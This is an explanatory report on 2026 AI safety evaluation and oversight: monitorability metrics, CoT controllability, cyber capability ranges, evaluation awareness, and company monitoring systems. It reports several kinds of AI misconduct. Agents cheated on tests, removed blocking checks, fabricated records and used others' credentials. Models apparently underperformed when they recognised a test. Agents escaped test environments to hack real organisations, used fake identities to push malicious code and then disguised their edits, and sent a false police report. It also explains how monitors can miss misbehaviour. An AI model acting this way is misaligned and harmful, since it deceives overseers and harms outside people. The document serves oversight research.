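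The paper accepts that a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting if training the reasoning directly made a model much safer. It takes no position on whether companies should show users the raw reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems that the company had missed, but the company would then be under pressure to train the reasoning to look harmless.

Weighing such trade-offs required a way to measure how much monitorability a model had lost. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that existing tests mostly used simple questions and didn't separate reasoning a model had to write from reasoning it merely tended to write. They also said it was unclear how much monitorability would be enough for safety.

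### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* provided a broad set of monitorability tests. Each score depends on both the model and the monitor, so it can rise because the model writes more clearly or because evaluators use a better monitor.

The measure is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a later study that uses it, explains, one multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate:

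g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of runs without the property that it doesn't flag. METR didn't report its results in this form, but its detector flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't, so its score would be 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.955. Because the score multiplies the two rates, a monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

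| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's detector | 99.3% | 96.2% | 0.955 |
| Flags every run | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags no run | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags half of all runs at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Even a detector with a high score can raise mostly false alarms if the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose METR's detector checked 100,000 runs, of which 100 involved cheating. It would catch about 99 of the 100 but would also flag 3.8% of the other 99,900, or nearly 3,800 runs, so only about one alarm in 39 would be genuine.

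Hint tests are also difficult to score because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a related score. If a model gives the hinted answer in 40% of runs without the hint and 70% with it, the hint accounts for at least 30 of every 70 such answers, or about 43%. If the monitor attributes 36% of the hinted answers to the hint, its score is 0.36 divided by 0.43, or about 0.84. A perfect monitor doesn't have to attribute every hinted answer to the hint, because the model would have given many of them anyway.

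### OpenAI's 13 evaluations

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments, the settings in which a model works on its tasks. In intervention tests, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. In process tests, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something researchers can check independently, such as whether the model tampered with a programming test.

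Some of the tests involve deception or bias, but others involve no misbehaviour. The harmless tests should remain usable if models misbehave less often, whereas testing whether a monitor catches cheating requires examples of cheating. OpenAI says it isn't known how well the tests predict failures in real use.

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A monitor can therefore do well on average and still miss most cases of one kind of misbehaviour.

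Large-scale reinforcement learning had been one of the main worries in July. OpenAI followed two of its frontier training runs and found no meaningful decline in monitorability, which rose in the early steps. This is evidence that scaling up such training had not already made the models' written reasoning less useful for monitoring, though two runs at one company can't rule out a decline with much more training.

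Larger models tended to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. OpenAI found this by comparing a family of models, the largest trained with about 100 times the initial training computation of the smallest. A larger model can do more of its reasoning internally for each word it writes. A developer could often get similar ability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would need more computing power to produce its answers and might be slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

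A developer can also question the model afterwards. When OpenAI asked models whether they had used a hint or done "something sketchy", the reasoning they produced in answering helped the monitor, especially if the model had originally written little. The replies alone helped less. A developer could reduce the cost by questioning the model only in suspicious cases.

The monitors improved with size and with more time to reason, and the extra reasoning helped more when they could read the other model's chain of thought. This matters for control because a weaker trusted model that can read the chain of thought could remain useful as a monitor for longer.

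### Can a model change its reasoning on purpose?

Good monitorability scores come mostly from models that weren't trying to defeat the monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, addresses the possibility that they might try. It studies CoT controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor. Researchers can't easily get a model to evade a monitor for reasons of its own, so as a proxy, they tell it how to write its reasoning and check whether it complies.

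The CoT-Control benchmark has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established test with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding a relevant word, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reports that current frontier models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two figures may be compatible, because that model was a year old and OpenAI's range covers only models that were current at the time. The Decoder adds that the models followed comparable instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so they had some ability to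 write as instructed.

The models often recognised that they were failing. GPT-5.2, instructed not to use the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already," and then used it four more times. Stronger models also tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning, even when it forbade them to, which would make attempts at concealment easy to spot.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would give models more control. The prompts it found worked on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new ones.

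OpenAI can't yet explain why controllability is so low, so there is no strong reason to expect it to stay low. The benchmark is also an imperfect substitute, because a model that can't write its reasoning in lowercase might still leave out one incriminating sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark could overestimate or underestimate the relevant ability, and treats it as an early warning.

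A model can therefore do well on one of the three measures and poorly on another. The models in METR's tests were often unfaithful about simple clues but still easy to monitor. Conversely, a perfectly faithful proof could be too difficult for a weak monitor to follow. Low controllability doesn't guarantee that a model can be monitored either. As OpenAI's penalised model shows, training can remove incriminating text from a model's reasoning even if the model can't remove it on request.

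Models with more control over their reasoning are not always harder to monitor. For example, a model that can reason in capital letters hides nothing by doing so. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that models better at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style were mostly easier to monitor, while those better at leaving material out were often harder to monitor. A single average for controllability combines both kinds of ability.

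### From experiments to industry practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, took up most of the advice in the July paper by Korbak and colleagues in an issue brief on CoT monitorability, published on 27 January 2026. It recommended that developers publish evaluations, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose training methods and data. The July paper had taken no position on showing raw reasoning to the public, but the Forum deliberately refrained from recommending it, so that companies wouldn't feel pressure to clean up the reasoning.

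Companies could depart from these four norms. Two begin with "all else equal", and the brief says that other considerations may override several of them. It recommends that developers report monitorability results "as appropriate", once standard evaluations exist. A company could follow the brief and still adopt a design that reasons without text if it judged the benefits large enough.

OpenAI made a more specific commitment in March 2026, when it began reporting controllability in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and said it would report it alongside monitorability for future frontier models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both figures are too low for the difference between them to mean much, but they provide a baseline for later models, such as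 GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also released monitorability evaluations for others to use. By November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had applied them to a different model, Beam, and compared it with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size that shows its full chain of thought. The Beam team first identified questions on which a hint changed the model's behaviour, then generated fresh responses to score. Reusing the first responses would have favoured questions on which the hint seemed to matter only by chance. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and on one test of whether a monitor could tell that a model was gaming its task.

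## 2026: capability tests meet much stronger models

When ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, the agents failed most of the tasks, and those failures were the main evidence that the models weren't yet dangerous. By mid-2026, the strongest models could pass many of the evaluators' hardest tests. Some models also cheated, wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, or attacked real organisations during an evaluation.

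### Three time horizons for one model

METR, the successor to ARC Evals, summarises a model's ability at software work as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, records how often it finishes each one, and calculates the time horizon from the results.

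In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model fails half the time. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the estimate requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR's longest tasks took people only about a day.

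In June, cheating made the problem worse. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

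| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this strong. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

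METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

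The problem extended beyond one model and one evaluator. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which someone reading only the final scores might miss. AISI says it later released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

### A network built to last through 2026

The British institute's hardest cyber tests use ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent must break into. In The Last Ones, the agent must complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No publicly released model had done this before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Mythos Preview then solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of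 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

These ranges had no staff or software defending them, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that in April the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and that it planned harder simulations.

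It spent five months building one of them, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders added stronger protections and, unlike in earlier ranges, didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it received no hints. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

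It published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

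The test was easier than its designers intended because a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute describing this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models can do after a break-in, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside.

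Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. Automated defences were running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. But the institute thinks that better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

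### What a solved test can still establish

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which at the usual 95% confidence level rules out only true success rates below about 78%. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row (0.78^12). For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the limit is about 76%.

Both models solved every completed run, so their scores can't show which is the better attacker, but the newer model took little more than a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. These results don't show how much harder a network either model could break into, so they set only a minimum for the models' abilities.

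OpenAI can still cite GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy as evidence that the model couldn't attack a hardened network by itself under these test conditions. For the Astra models, the company has to rely on safeguards instead.

A solved range remains useful for testing weaker models. The British institute uses its older ranges to measure how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the frontier. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and testing them on Zero Energy could help show when they do.

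The institute plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the range and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has taken a different approach with FrontierCyber, which has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
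|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This test is still hard enough to measure stronger models. However, both models did better on the challenges labeled hard than on those labeled medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for models.

### Scores and real harm

Even a test on which models score far below the maximum may not predict what a person could do with a model. In biology, models had scored well on written questions, but developers had little evidence from laboratories. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices attempted work in a wet laboratory, where people handle biological materials. On the main measure, 5.2% of participants with AI assistance succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

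With 153 participants, those percentages are about four people in one group and five in the other. One more success in the first group would have nearly erased the difference. A rough calculation puts the true success rate with AI between about a fifth and nearly three times the rate without it. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models helped on this measure, but it can't rule out that they doubled a novice's chances.

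The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't establish what their successors could do. Anthropic had already complained that laboratory trials take too long to keep up with new models. But without such trials, evaluators have to use tests that involve no laboratory work to infer what an amateur could achieve.

Outside experts can reach different conclusions about the same model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, which is possible, but the testers may have measured different skills. OpenAI is now developing four representative scenarios to analyse in more detail how a model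 might contribute to a biological attack.

Test scores are a better guide to real harm in cybersecurity because a simulated attack uses many of the same steps as a real one. Even so, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many companies are less secure than the simulation, a comparison Haigh made himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

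### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt scores. The usual worry is that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse in six models at OpenAI.

Researchers tested whether agents running on six models respect warnings they come across during a task, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of the same models' real use in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, they wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared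 with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

A model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Runs in which a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was only 22.8% when a model guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. These failures are understandable, because an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick may think it should ignore the warning.

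These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since a confusing scenario could produce both a wrong guess and a wrong action. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised performance substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective matter, at least in this test. The comparison with real use is weaker because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

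When a model writes that it might be in a test, that is evidence that it considered the possibility. It doesn't show that the model was sure or acted differently as a result. Exame (2026) adds that it doesn't prove the model deliberately hid anything. The suspicion can also be wrong, as it was whenever a model wrote it while doing real work for a Codex user. A model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one, because a chain of thought can leave out things that influence behaviour.

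Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether these statements affect behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or deleted them partway through the reasoning of open models, which had only a limited effect, according to a draft report by Jonnalagadda (2026). But in November, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was in a test. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, the model did so in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

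Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on the author's wider set of tempting environments, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it also cheated when the author then gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test designed to catch cheating could make a model look much more honest than it is. METR had a similar worry in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because people could detect it, and worried that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

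*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Models don't need an obvious clue to recognize a test. In April 2026, the British institute placed an open-source agent in a sealed test environment after trying to remove identifying information. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

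OpenAI's main response is to make tests more like real use. Its paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* simulates how people will use a model and measures how often the model misbehaves. Models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely in the simulation as in real use. The simulation gave a better forecast than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, counting only kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. But a small inconsistency in a simulated tool's reply can still reveal that a situation is artificial, and stronger models notice more of these inconsistencies.

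In December, OpenAI said it would combine fixed tests with observation during training and use, and with AI agents that search for failures. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, or fabricated records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out that the agents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

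### When evaluations reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

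On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that configuration errors at Irregular, the outside testing company, may explain how models escaped.

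The British institute had an incident in the same month, while running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos rate is a poor guide to other settings, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

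In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute has found no resulting harm in the outside world, though it says several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

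The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from its test environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to see the models' full ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because the institute hadn't thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction. The institute still doesn't know when the agents understood that their targets were real.

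### Tighter tests

The institute's security team noticed the activity during general checks on its computers on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, and is reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

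OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. It introduced isolated test environments for its most capable models, restricted their access to networks and tools, and broadened its monitoring of agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also promised guidance and security measures for outside testers.

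By the time of the Zero Energy results, the British institute was running its hardest range with the internet off and monitoring the agents separately. This protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack, in which a criminal's agent could look things up and download tools. A sealed environment may also make a model more likely to suspect it is being tested, so evaluators can't easily maximise both safety and realism.

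The institute has also recreated the July situation offline, using software to simulate every website, developer and code project the agent dealt with. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through a third party's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. The limits of the task often appeared in Astra's reasoning before it exceeded them.

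Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 when the institute gave GPT-6 Astra clearer instructions, telling it that anything not listed was out of bounds. But the model sometimes recognised that the environment was simulated, which may have affected its behaviour, so neither figure measures how often it would attack a real project.

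## 2026: companies monitor their own AI agents

AI companies also use their strongest models as agents that write code and run experiments inside the company. These agents often have broad access to internal systems, so one that misbehaves could do a lot of damage. Between June and October 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how they monitor these agents. All three have other AI models review the agents' work, and all three rely heavily on the agents' chain of thought. Over the same months, evidence grew that the chain of thought was becoming less reliable.

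### Control in daily use

At the second ControlConf, in April 2026, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described control systems that their companies were already running. According to *ControlConf 2026*, OpenAI was using frontier models to read the traffic of its internal coding agents, including their chains of thought. Anthropic had added an "auto mode" to its programming agent, Claude Code, in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead, so users don't have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta had also begun to report sabotage evaluations in their system cards. In these tests, an agent receives an ordinary task and a hidden second one, and the testers check whether it can complete the second without alerting a monitor.

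OpenAI said its monitors had found several kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. The lack of scheming is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a scheming model would try to hide its plans. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI couldn't yet measure with confidence how many cases its monitors missed in real work, though the monitors had found some that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. In the spring, the best reason to trust the finding was that frontier models had very little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

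Most keynote speakers thought that most of the danger still lay ahead. Several talks used a fairly early forecast, in which AI can automate coding by mid-2028 and superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. The misbehaviour that control researchers can study today mostly isn't scheming, so what they learn from it may not apply when the danger is greater. Aryan Bhatt argued that many current techniques would need substantial changes, or would stop working, if companies lost readable chains of thought or moved to models that keep learning while in use.

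Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described another kind of model that control researchers had neglected. His "fitness seekers" mostly aim to score well on the current task and have no long-term plan. Such a model might do sloppy work where nobody can easily check it, which is close to Wentworth's worry about slop. Its motives could also shift during use, for instance through memory shared with other agents.

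The opening talk raised the possibility that the field has enough safety techniques and that the constraint is how much capability companies will give up to use them. That would make outside checks more important. Tanya Verma, a co-founder of Tinfoil, proposed running outside auditors' software in secure hardware next to a company's models, so that the auditors could verify that the checks had taken place without seeing the company's confidential work.

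### Google DeepMind's roadmap

On 18 June, Google DeepMind published its AI Control Roadmap, a plan for treating its own agents as possible rogue insiders. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) lists quiet sabotage and the misuse of sensitive access among the dangers. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare the arrangement to a driving instructor who trusts the student but can still brake using dual controls. The company gives agents more permissions as their behaviour justifies it.

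Google DeepMind started from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods real hackers use, to work out what a rogue agent might do. The company divides each possible attack into smaller steps so that staff can look for the early ones and run drills. Trusted AI systems then review the working agents' reasoning, actions and plans.

In the roadmap, a model's ability to evade detection determines which of four levels of detection is required, and its ability to carry out an attack determines which of three levels of prevention and response is required. If a possible action is minor and easy to reverse, a monitor can read the transcript later and staff can repair any damage. If the action could be as serious as a major cyberattack, the monitor has to block it before it happens. Google DeepMind currently reads the chain of thought, but expects to need closer analysis of models' behaviour, and perhaps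 of their internal workings, once models learn to hide their reasoning.

Shah and Flynn propose three measurements: coverage (the share of traffic that the company monitors), recall (the share of misbehaviour in that traffic that the monitors catch) and time to response. A system needs to do well on all three. If a company monitors 90% of its traffic and catches 80% of the misbehaviour there, it catches 72% of the total, assuming the misbehaviour is evenly spread. Even catching all the misbehaviour does little good if the company responds after the harm has happened.

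An internal prototype monitor at Google DeepMind has reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks and passed suspicious cases to people. Most of the events it flagged showed no hostile intent. The agents had usually misunderstood something or tried too hard to do what the user wanted. Google DeepMind used the results to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, so that staff can respond quickly to problems such as accidental data deletion.

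The review is useful evidence about what monitors find in ordinary work. But Shah and Flynn gave no recall figure when they announced it, so it doesn't show how much the prototype missed. Flynn told Fortune that part of the roadmap was already in use, but Google DeepMind hasn't specified which part, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology publication that compared the three companies. Diario TI also found no published outside review of Google DeepMind's system.

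### Anthropic's August risk report

In mid-August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the report covers three subjects: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

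The report's length and candour persuaded at least one sceptic, Zvi Mowshowitz, who admits in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports. He found some of the contents alarming, but thought Anthropic had disclosed a great deal that it could have kept private.

Anthropic mostly monitors internal use after the fact. Diario TI reports that an automated system reads the transcripts using models weaker than the ones they check, an approach Redwood had proposed. A separate monitor searches the training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. Such training could teach them to hide the cheating, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

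Outside researchers tested the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and found gaps in coverage at both, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) and Diario TI.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. This matters because Anthropic has had trouble finding research tests that are hard enough, which suggests that the models' limits are already becoming difficult to confirm. METR's review was also limited because Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication.

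On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic did not discover until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The company disclosed the case on 9 October along with other unintended actions, including exploiting flaws in outside software. It has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. It described the new system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Business Today, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models, along with all internal use of Codex.

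NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system of four layers, with the cheapest checks first:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity they pass to the next layer.
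- **Layer 1** is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to this layer.
- **Layer 2** is an investigative agent that reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code in isolation. One version looks for emergencies, such as an escape from a test environment, and another looks for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
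- **Layer 3** handles sensitive work. It compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

To test the system, OpenAI ran it on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That would probably have left enough time to stop the attack.

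However, OpenAI ran this replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The company also knew how the incident had unfolded when it expanded the system. A replay of one famous attack can't show how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one, or how many false alarms they raise on a normal day. It also can't show how quickly staff would have understood and acted on the warning they would have received.

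A September incident provides better evidence, because the monitors had to detect a real problem while it was happening. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This account also comes from OpenAI, and it describes only one success.

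OpenAI has since come to rely less on any one safeguard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it says it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. During training, when it knows least about a model's aims, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. Once people use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so its aims and the limits built into the surrounding software matter more.

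### Ninety true alerts and 9,999 false ones

Several layers of monitoring are useful because serious violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, of which 100 contain a violation, and a monitor detects 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. It will raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 1,680 hours to check them all, which is most of a working year.

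A second monitor can check the flagged transcripts before anyone reads them. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, the pile shrinks quickly:

| After this many checks | Violations still flagged | Harmless transcripts still flagged | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

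After two checks, the same person could read every alert in about 30 hours. But each check also misses some violations, and after three the company would have missed 27 of the original 100. Real monitors will probably do worse than the figures in the table, because two similar models may make the same mistakes. If the first monitor flags a harmless transcript, the second may well flag it too.

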